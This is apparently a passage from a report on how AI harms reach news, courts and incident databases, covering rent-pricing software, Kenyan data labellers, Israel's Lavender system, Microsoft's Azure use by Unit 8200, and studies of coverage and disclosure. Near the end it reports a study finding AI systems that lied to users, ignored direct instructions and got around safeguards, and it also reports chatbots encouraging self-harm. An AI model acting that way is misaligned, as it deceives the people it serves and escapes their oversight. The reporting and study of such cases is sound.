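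Economists have since produced better evidence. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) studied rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. If the software only helps landlords react faster, its users should cut rents sooner in a recession. They did so between 2008 and 2010, when they charged less than comparable landlords and filled more apartments. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and filled fewer, which would be expected from either faster reactions or coordination.

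To test whether the software helped landlords coordinate or only react faster, Calder-Wang and Kim looked at neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same program. Rents there were higher and occupancy was lower. Faster reactions alone cannot explain that combination, although higher costs in those neighbourhoods could. They then modelled how tenants choose apartments and compared actual rents with those expected if landlords maximised their own profits or their joint profits. The joint-profit model fitted better for users of the same program in the period before RealPage bought its main competitor in 2017. They found no significant sign of coordination between users of different programs.

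Calder-Wang and Kim estimated the extra cost at $25 a month for each of about 4.2 million apartments. That comes to $1.26 billion a year, though the paper gives about $1.5 billion. In slides from the same month, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) put the cost at $53 a month. The White House (2024) estimated almost $4 billion for 2023. RealPage told Bisnow that the White House had wrongly assumed that all property managers coordinate. The White House also left out any benefit to tenants from more responsive pricing.

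These studies give fairly good evidence that users of the software charged more than competition would have allowed, but how much more is very uncertain. Calder-Wang and Kim say that they did not detect an act of coordination or apply any legal test of collusion. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are studying whether shared information could raise rents without collusion (*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, 2026). The data also end in 2019, before the steep increases that Bowen boasted about.

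### A case under an old law

Tenants and officials could act at once under the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. ProPublica reported that within about six weeks of the story, renters had filed three lawsuits, members of Congress had sent three letters to federal agencies, and the Justice Department had opened an investigation. Four senators also wrote to RealPage's chief executive. *Warren, Smith, Sanders, Markey Question RealPage CEO on YieldStar* (2022), the announcement from Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office, quotes the story's description of the software in its opening lines.

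The legal argument predated the story. In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the FTC, suggested testing pricing algorithms by replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If it is illegal for Bob to collect competitors' confidential plans and tell them all what to charge, it is probably illegal for software too. There was also a precedent in the airline industry. Jeffrey Roper, one of YieldStar's main designers, had earlier worked on fares at Alaska Airlines, one of eight carriers that settled with the Justice Department over price-fixing through shared software.

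The department had also examined RealPage in 2017, when the company wanted to buy its largest competitor in rent-setting software. A paralegal who worked on that review told ProPublica that staff had spoken to competing software firms and large landlords, but not to renters. Some staff had concerns, according to another source, but political appointees let the purchase go ahead. Officials therefore knew the company and had the law and the argument for a case five years before the story, but did not sue. This is good evidence that the reporting made a difference. The story also came at a favourable time, because rents were driving inflation in 2022 and the Biden administration wanted to enforce antitrust law more aggressively.

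The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants the following January. The Trump administration continued the case, and the department announced a settlement with RealPage on 24 November 2025. A judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

Under the settlement, RealPage generally may not use one landlord's private data to recommend another's rent. It may still train its models on landlords' private data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, and each landlord must set its own. RealPage must also stop surveying landlords for private information and accept a monitor for three years.

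ProPublica reported that RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. The company said the settlement formalised changes it had "already made or planned", which suggests that much of the effect came from three years of legal pressure rather than the settlement's final terms. Landlords can still use the same program, so tenants depend on the monitor to notice if the permitted data produce the same result.

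Renters have received more from their own lawsuits. In October 2026 a federal court in Nashville approved settlements of nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Spread evenly over 4.2 million apartments, that would be about $86 each before lawyers' fees, enough to cover the extra cost for roughly three and a half months at the lower estimate. States have also continued their lawsuits. WSOC-TV confirmed that North Carolina's claims survived the federal deal, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) reports that a court refused to dismiss that lawsuit in the autumn.

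### The bans on shared pricing software

San Francisco became the first city to ban such software in September 2024, and RealPage soon stopped using competitors' private data there. Eight more cities passed bans between January and July 2025, including Minneapolis, San Diego and Seattle, where a landlord can be fined $7,500 for each use. Shelterforce traces this legislation to ProPublica's report, but by then councils could also rely on the Justice Department's much more detailed complaint.

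New York and California enacted laws restricting pricing software in October 2025. California's AB 325 was signed first, but New York's law took effect sooner, in December, which is probably why Multifamily Dive calls New York's the first state ban. New York prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates between them. California's law covers every industry. Squire Patton Boggs explains that it applies when the software is part of an agreement that restrains trade, or when one firm coerces another into adopting a recommended price. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists a similar law in Connecticut.

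The industry fought these laws. RealPage sued Berkeley over its ban, arguing it was unconstitutional, and the city suspended the ban to avoid an expensive case. Colorado's governor vetoed a bill that both chambers had passed. A trade group whose sponsors included RealPage supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress dropped in mid-2025. RealPage also asked a federal court to block New York's law. These efforts delayed some of the bans but didn't solve the company's underlying problem, because price-fixing was illegal even without a new law.

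### The workers who labelled text for OpenAI

A company needs many examples that people have labelled to build a filter that recognises abusive text. OpenAI hired Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco, which gave the labelling to about three dozen people in Kenya. From November 2021 they read passages describing child sexual abuse, torture, suicide and other violence, and marked each by type. The filter trained on their labels helped keep such material out of ChatGPT.

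Billy Perrigo of *TIME* had payslips, contracts and other internal documents, and interviewed four of the workers. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. All four said the job had damaged their mental health. One had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child.

Sama gave a higher range for take-home pay, $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, and said the $12.50 also covered offices, benefits and supervisors. It disputed the workers' account of how many passages they had to read and said the workers could see counsellors. OpenAI said labelling was a necessary step in limiting harmful content, and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. The two pay ranges overlap, so the replies did little to weaken the main finding. OpenAI's reply also shows how outsourcing divides responsibility,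 because the company that designed the task did not employ the people who did it.

Neither company had much left to change. Sama had ended the OpenAI work in February 2022, the same month that *TIME* published an earlier exposé of its moderation work for Facebook. Eight days before the OpenAI story came out, Sama announced that it was withdrawing from all such work. The pay may also have been legal. Kenya had no single minimum wage, and the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was about $1.52 an hour, within the range of pay that *TIME* reported.

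The workers then turned to political action. On 1 May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on ChatGPT, Facebook or TikTok voted in Nairobi to form a union. That July, four former Sama workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate working conditions and regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work. In Washington, Democrats led by Senator Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal wrote to nine technology companies, including OpenAI, about the treatment of data workers. None of these efforts produced a binding rule on data labelling.

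The main court cases are about Facebook. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator whose account was central to the 2022 exposé, sued Meta and Sama in Kenya that May. More than 180 moderators brought another case in 2023 over mass dismissals. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it had no office there, but the Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024. The ruling could help future labellers sue a foreign client, though it did not decide whether Meta had mistreated anyone.

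Kenya's government was a difficult ally because it wanted more outsourcing jobs. In December 2024 President William Ruto said the law had been changed so that nobody could take outsourcing companies to court again. The bill he appeared to mean, which would protect foreign clients from workers' claims, was still before the Senate.

No AI law described so far sets standards for the pay or health of people who label data. The EU's AI Act mentions labelling in its rules on data quality, which require developers of high-risk systems to consider whether the labels are suitable, but not how the work affected the people who produced them. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, covers only work done in the EU. A directive on companies' supply chains could cover abuses abroad, but lawmakers narrowed it to very large companies before it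 applied.

### Lavender

The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in *+972* and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned from data on known members and looked for similar features in other people. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

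According to the officers, the army approved the use of these lists after staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were correct. If that sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no real connection to the groups. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", signalled when a marked man was at home. Two officers said the army had at times allowed strikes on junior militants that were each expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians.

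Israel's military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called the system "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It also said analysts had to examine each target independently, and that it assessed every strike for excessive harm to civilians. The denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture at Tel Aviv University in early 2023, in which an intelligence commander described a machine-learning tool that ranked people by their likely connection to a militant group. *The Guardian* reported on a recording of the lecture a week after the Lavender story.

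The six accounts are detailed and come from people with direct experience, but the officers were anonymous and *+972* published no file from the system. Outsiders cannot check the 37,000 or the 90%, and the 37,000 is not a count of people the army attacked because of a score. *The New York Times* found independent support for part of the story in December 2024, when it reported that an order from the first day of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. People set that limit, and it would have been just as deadly with a target list compiled by hand.

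The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said within two days that he was deeply troubled by the reports, and the White House said it was looking into them. No binding rule on such systems followed. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission's 2021 proposal had already left out military systems, and Parliament approved the final text three weeks before the Lavender story, so the story came too late to influence the exclusion. Even without the exclusion, the Act would hardly have applied to an Israeli system used in Gaza.

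Diplomats had a process for regulating autonomous weapons, but it mainly concerned machines that select and attack targets without human intervention. Officers still approved the targets Lavender named, however brief their review. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI more broadly, which asked countries for their views. The resolution grew out of talks that the Netherlands and South Korea had begun before the war.

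### Why Microsoft acted

On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian*, *+972* and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They relied on leaked company documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Much of the material was in a data centre in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to research bombing targets in Gaza.

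Microsoft ordered an outside review nine days later. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians anywhere. The company based its decision on its own business records, without reading the customer's data.

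The reporting very probably caused this decision. Microsoft had already carried out a review after earlier stories and staff protests, and announced in May that it had found no evidence that its products had been used to harm people in Gaza. The August articles named a particular unit, product and data centre for the company to check, and Smith thanked *The Guardian* for its work. Employees had also continued to protest, occupying his office in late August, and some investors were asking questions.

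The practical effect is much less certain. Unit 8200 appeared to move the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article, and sources told *The Guardian* that it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. It had enforced its own terms of service, which it can change, without an order from any regulator. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection authority to investigate, which could show whether European privacy law also applied.

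### What decided the outcomes

| | Rent software | Data workers | Lavender | Microsoft and Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | American company, landlords and tenants | Kenyan workers, American companies | Israeli army acting in Gaza | American company, data in Europe |
| Standing of those harmed | Millions of voters | Few votes or allies where AI law is written | No vote in Israel or in the countries debating AI rules | The same, but employees spoke up for them |
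| Law or rule to apply | Sherman Act | Kenyan labour law, largely untested on foreign clients | Law of war, with no court able to obtain the system | Microsoft's terms of service |
| Organised opposition | Software company and landlords | Outsourcing industry and Kenya's president | A government at war | A valuable military customer |
| Result | Settlements and bans | No labelling law | No binding rule | Some services withdrawn |

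Rent-setting software reached the policy agenda without a vivid victim, while thousands of deaths in Gaza were not enough to put military targeting there. The quality of the evidence doesn't explain the results either. *TIME* had payslips and contracts, which proved its main claim more directly than anything ProPublica published about the effect of software on rents.

Having a law that a court could enforce seems to have mattered most. The law of war already covered Israel's use of Lavender, since it requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian deaths, but no court has made Israel hand over the system or its records. American courts, by contrast, had power over RealPage and could make its landlord clients testify.

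The political standing of the affected groups helps explain the new laws better than it explains the lawsuits. A judge in Nashville would have had to hear the tenants' case however few they were. City councils had strong reason to side with renters, who are numerous and vote locally. The Kenyan labellers could embarrass OpenAI in front of American legislators but could not vote for them, and their own president was courting the industry they complained about.

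Opposition was strong in all four cases, so it cannot alone explain the different outcomes. RealPage won a veto in Colorado and a delay in Berkeley, but it still had to answer claims under an existing law it had no realistic chance of getting repealed. The labellers had to ask for a new law, which their opponents only had to block.

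## What news coverage of AI harm records and what it leaves out

Every harm described so far reached a reporter, a court or a campaign group, and adding more cases like these would not reveal the harms that reached none of them. Studies of thousands of articles, incident records and company filings give a better idea of what is missing, although most of these studies also start from the news.

### Which harms get covered

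In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) counted the negative impacts that online news in 27 countries attributed to AI or expected from it. They searched an index of world news for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that used any of 41 AI terms. They kept only those from national outlets with a known political leaning and downloaded the 42,853 articles they could access. OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked out the articles that described AI's impacts and summarised each negative one in a sentence. It found 47,731 negative impacts in 16,312 articles and sorted them into categories.

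| Category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Emotional harm, overreliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

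The shares add up to more than 100% because an article can mention several kinds of harm. The shares are a poor guide to what lawmakers did. Content safety appeared in about a sixth as many articles as societal risks, yet it includes sexual deepfakes, which led to a federal law in the United States and a ban in the EU. The method also counts a columnist's passing remark about extinction the same as a six-month investigation.

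The sample leaves out Latin America and everything published in other languages. Paywalls and dead links removed about three-quarters of the articles, probably including many from newspapers that can afford long investigations. GPT-4o was unreliable at recognising six of the twelve categories, among them system failures and the concentration of power, so the researchers dropped those six. Environmental harm came last among the remaining six, but its rank among all twelve is unknown.

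Societal risks ranked first and legal risks second in every region, but the lower rankings varied more. Content safety appeared in 15.6% of articles from the Middle East but 6.2% of those from Asia, and existential risk was most common in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental harm less often (0.7% against 2.4%). Outlets at both ends of the political spectrum covered risks more than those in the centre. Some of the regional comparisons by political leaning rely on very few articles, with only 25 from right-leaning outlets in Asia and one from a left-leaning outlet in the Middle East.

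The same team's follow-up, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), covered six countries and used a different set of categories, which GPT-4o recognised much more reliably. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones, but the victims were different. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and on the arrest of Porcha Woodruff in Detroit. Legislators who read different outlets could therefore all put "AI bias" on the agenda but want opposite remedies.

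In the follow-up, harms from people's relationships with AI, such as overreliance, got the least coverage, at 9.3% of articles. Such a ranking can go out of date within a year. The follow-up's data end in October 2024, the month Sewell Setzer's death became public, so they miss nearly all the reporting on chatbots, delusion and suicide.

Companies have long had a large influence on ordinary AI coverage. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of reporting in six British outlets. Most articles started from an industry concern, and more of the sources came from industry than from any other group. Investigations are an exception, which is one reason they matter so much to the record of harm.

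### How articles become official evidence

An incident database is a public catalogue of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that advises governments. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains how each gets its material.

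Volunteers submit cases to the AI Incident Database, most of them by sending in an article they have read, and human editors decide what to include. The database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote. Of 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people, so the database depends heavily on what those people happen to read.

The OECD monitor is automated. A news service supplies groups of articles about the same event, and language models classify the event as an incident, a hazard that could lead to one, or irrelevant. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so renewed coverage of an old event, such as when a lawsuit over a death comes to trial months later, may create a second incident and raise the total.

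Once an article is in a database, officials and researchers can cite it as a statistic without mentioning the reporter. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, for example, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used 9,705 database entries, each represented by one news article, to classify what organisations do after an AI failure. They caution that a reported response may be only a promise. Allaham and colleagues took some of the search terms for their six-country study from articles in the AI Incident Database, so past coverage affected which new coverage they found.

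### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. The table follows two harms, both based on their examples, through these filters.

| Filter | A self-driving car kills a pedestrian in the United States | A credit model penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English |
|---|---|---|
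| Detection: someone can notice the harm | A person is dead | Applicants pay more or get no loan, but can't see how their neighbours fared |
| Attribution: someone recognises AI as a cause | Nobody was driving | Applicants blame their own finances |
| Recording: a record exists and survives | Police reports and the car's data | The bank keeps the scores but never compares postcodes |
| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | A regulator investigates and reporters follow | No applicant can afford to sue, and no journalist hears of it |
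| Capture: the database finds the report | Dozens of articles in English | There is no article to find |
| Scope: the report fits the database's definition | A death clearly counts | A general article on unfair lending might not count as an incident |

The credit model may have harmed far more people. Its victims could drop out at any of the first four filters, and eventually the bank replaces the model before anyone identifies the problem. The Dutch parents were stuck at the second filter for years because they could not have known that a model had scored their applications.

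The losses compound from one filter to the next. If, for illustration, half of all harms passed each filter, people would notice 3,200 of 6,400 harms and connect 1,600 of them with AI, and so on until 100 reached the database. The real pass rates are unknown and surely unequal. They are likely to be highest for sudden, shocking harms to English speakers with the means to complain, and lowest for slow harms to poor or remote communities.

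### How many chatbot conversations encouraged self-harm?

Even when cases reach a database, it can be unclear what to count. Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support from them. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimate how many instances of harm each represented.

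There were two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. Of the 2025 entries, six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests and three were composite reports about a general problem. One composite report was based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and another on a survey of chatbot characters designed to promote harm. Those two account for nearly all of the 10,014 to 110,025 instances that the model assigned to 2025.

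The OECD monitor has the same problem. It had 77 matching entries for 2025, but three cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and composites by hand.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Instances of harm assigned to those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |
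| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The harm grew by two-thirds, sixfold or at least five-thousandfold, depending on the row. A politician who wanted to show an alarming trend could mislead people while citing the database accurately.

The last two rows come from figures on chatbot use and from OpenAI's data on how its models responded. They suggest that the number of harmful replies rose, but use grew faster, so the share of conversations containing one fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use grew while risk fell at only 59%. They had to assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. The percentages are probably also too high, because OpenAI had measured its models on especially challenging conversations. Still, this rough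 estimate is more informative than the entries, since it at least distinguishes a product becoming more dangerous from one becoming more popular.

### What companies tell investors

Companies could fill some of these gaps, since they know about failures that no reporter has heard of. In the United States, SEC-registered companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether those disclosures cover the harms in three incident databases.

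One paper matched 1,901 incidents to filings that the companies involved had made before and after each incident. The test was lenient, since a filing only had to warn about the same type of risk, not mention the incident itself. Even so, half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had disclosed neither beforehand nor in its next filing.

The results depended heavily on who bore the harm. Company filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini generated a message telling a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned of the first kind of risk in its filings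 but not the second.

Chance does not explain the difference. Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents to estimate what share of the harms to society earlier filings would cover by chance. The estimate was 29%, but the real figure was 1%. A more likely reason is that a failed product can bring a recall or a lawsuit, which costs investors money, whereas individuals cannot easily sue over damage to a country's press.

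Disclosure has improved for harms other than those to society. The share of all incidents whose risk type was missing from filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But for harms to society, the share was still 96% from 2024 onwards.

Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their SEC filings. That count leaves out blog posts and press statements, and the study could not include private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. The incidents also came from databases built mostly on news, so a harm that both reporters and companies missed could not appear in the study. Within those limits, the study shows that news is still the main public source because companies have very little obligation to tell the public whom their AI has hurt.

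### Harms that build slowly or look too technical

News reports usually need an event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, shows how this affects the record. Of these incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor and the rest from two other databases. The most common direct harm was sexualisation, with 316 incidents, followed by sexual exploitation with 131. Addiction and compulsive use accounted for 79. The study's list of possible harms also included desensitisation, but it found no incidents of it.

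Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that sexualisation outweighs emotional dependence. When boys in Almendralejo shared fake nudes of their classmates, there were pictures and a date, and parents could go to the police. There is no comparable evidence or date when a child gradually comes to prefer a chatbot to other children, and the parents may not notice for a year. Dependence could be much more common than sexual deepfakes or much rarer, and we cannot tell which from these data.

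Technical misbehaviour by AI systems, such as scheming, goes unreported for a different reason. An AI system schemes when it covertly pursues goals its users or developers do not share. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) expected newspapers to miss most scheming because an AI agent that deceives a programmer or deletes some files rarely makes a good human story. They therefore searched X, where users post screenshots of their AI systems' behaviour and links to whole conversations.

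Researchers identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026 from 183,420 transcripts posted on X. Some systems had lied to users, ignored direct instructions or got around safeguards. None of the incidents was catastrophic. The monthly number of incidents rose by a factor of 4.9 over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose by a factor of only 1.7, so increased discussion probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Growing use of AI agents could explain part of it. The sample is biased because people who post about AI on X are unusually interested in the subject, and anyone can fake a screenshot. But the researchers found hundreds of cases of a kind that news-based databases seldom contain.

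### Why newsrooms miss harms

Some of the gaps in coverage come from the conditions reporters work under. In November 2025, 100 journalists, researchers and other experts from nearly 50 countries met in Kuala Lumpur to discuss how to investigate technology. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's report on the meeting, *The Investigative Agenda for Technology and AI Journalism*, lists secrecy around AI systems, legal risk, scarce resources and unequal access to data and expertise among the main obstacles.

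Secrecy affects where reporters look. ProPublica studied risk scores and Lighthouse Reports studied welfare-fraud models in places where officials would release records, not necessarily where the harm was worst. A government that refuses every records request may have a more harmful system but will get less critical coverage of it.

Investigations are also expensive, because a single story may take dozens of interviews or information requests. A small newsroom that spends months on a system may find nothing wrong and have nothing to publish. If it finds something, a rich company can threaten to sue, and the defence may cost more than the reporting. This gives editors a reason to prefer stories with leaked documents or a finished court case, where the proof already exists.

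Language is another barrier. A good investigation in Swahili or Portuguese may change local policy but never appear in a study of English-language news. Some contributors to the AI Incident Database use Google Translate to search for foreign cases, but they can only find published ones. GIJN's participants thought that access to tools, data and expertise was especially unequal in the Global South, so fewer investigations get written there.

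### Who pays for reporting on AI

Foundations pay for some of the work that newsrooms can't afford. The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that funds journalism, offers fellowships for investigations of AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters for three months and then places them in newsrooms for nine. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* lists *TIME*, *MIT Technology Review* and CBS News among past hosts.

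In October 2026 the Tarbell Center promised news organisations at least $10 million by the end of 2027. The money can pay for new reporting teams, among other things (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The first grant was $480,000 for an NPR video podcast presented by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. Roose had previously reported Sewell Setzer's death for the *Times*. NPR will get another $250,000 for a separate project (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

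Tarbell's donors have strong views about AI. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, described Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement, many of whose members worry most about catastrophe. According to Manifund's grant database page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, the organisation has received about $26 million, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also funds AI safety research.

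In October 2025, NBC News published an article by a Tarbell fellow about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI risks. *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the author and that the institute helped fund Tarbell. The Washington Examiner's otherwise critical *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* acknowledges that NBC had included a disclosure about Tarbell.

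Tarbell replied that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. The institute's money also looks small, at about 0.6% of the total in Manifund's database. But the blogger Stephen Downes pointed out that Tarbell had already exercised influence by choosing the fellows. A firewall does not answer that objection, because a funder that never interferes with the writing can still affect which subjects get a full-time reporter. For instance, when Tarbell invited proposals for smaller grants, it asked for stories about the most advanced models, leading AI companies and their lobbying, which leaves less room for stories about a city's welfare software.

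However, the evidence that donors have steered coverage towards catastrophe is weak. The Washington Examiner's own list of subjects fellows had covered includes cheating with AI, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres. Readers can also check a document or dataset regardless of who paid the reporter. Comparing funded reporters' coverage with that of their colleagues at the same outlets would be more informative.

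AI companies fund journalism too, though mostly to encourage newsrooms to use AI. Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program* (2024) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had each committed $2.5 million in cash, plus credits for their services, to a programme that began with five American local news organisations. OpenAI (2026) announced tools and training for journalists and journalism students in September. The Pulitzer Center argues that technology companies' earlier funding often went to regions where they faced the most regulatory pressure. The centre is not a neutral judge, because it competes with those companies for influence over newsrooms, but a newsroom that depends on a company's money does have a reason to hesitate before investigating it.

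### What mandatory reporting would change

A legal duty to report incidents would make the record less dependent on journalists' budgets and interests, but existing duties are narrow. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to national authorities, and those involving the most powerful general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of "serious" excludes many harms. California's SB 53 and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only a handful of developers and mostly extreme events, and neither requires public disclosure.

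*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader proposal, under which companies would disclose severe AI incidents much as they already disclose serious cyberattacks. Lesser incidents would go into a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on the one in which American pilots report their mistakes. Several of the report's contributors work for insurers, which need such data to set prices. Sean McGregor, who created the AI Incident Database, contributed to both this report and the study of the six filters.

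Publication matters as much as the duty to report. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. A confidential report lets a regulator investigate, but it doesn't help a customer choose another product or a journalist notice a pattern. Reports also need to arrive quickly, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the EU's deadlines of two to 15 days would be too slow in an emergency.

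In the earlier illustration, half of all harms passed each filter. A public duty that every company obeyed might remove the filters of recording, disclosure and capture. The database would then hold 800 of the 6,400 harms instead of 100, and they would no longer be mainly those that made good stories in English. The other 5,600 would still be missing because nobody had noticed them, connected them with AI or thought they met the definition.

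Incident reports would miss some of the harms in this history. RealPage would have been very unlikely to file one about a rent that was $25 too high, because its software was doing what landlords had bought it to do, and criminals who use AI for fraud do not report themselves. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems for harms that are very common or too private for anyone to report. OpenAI published data of this kind when it estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of distress, but it did so voluntarily.
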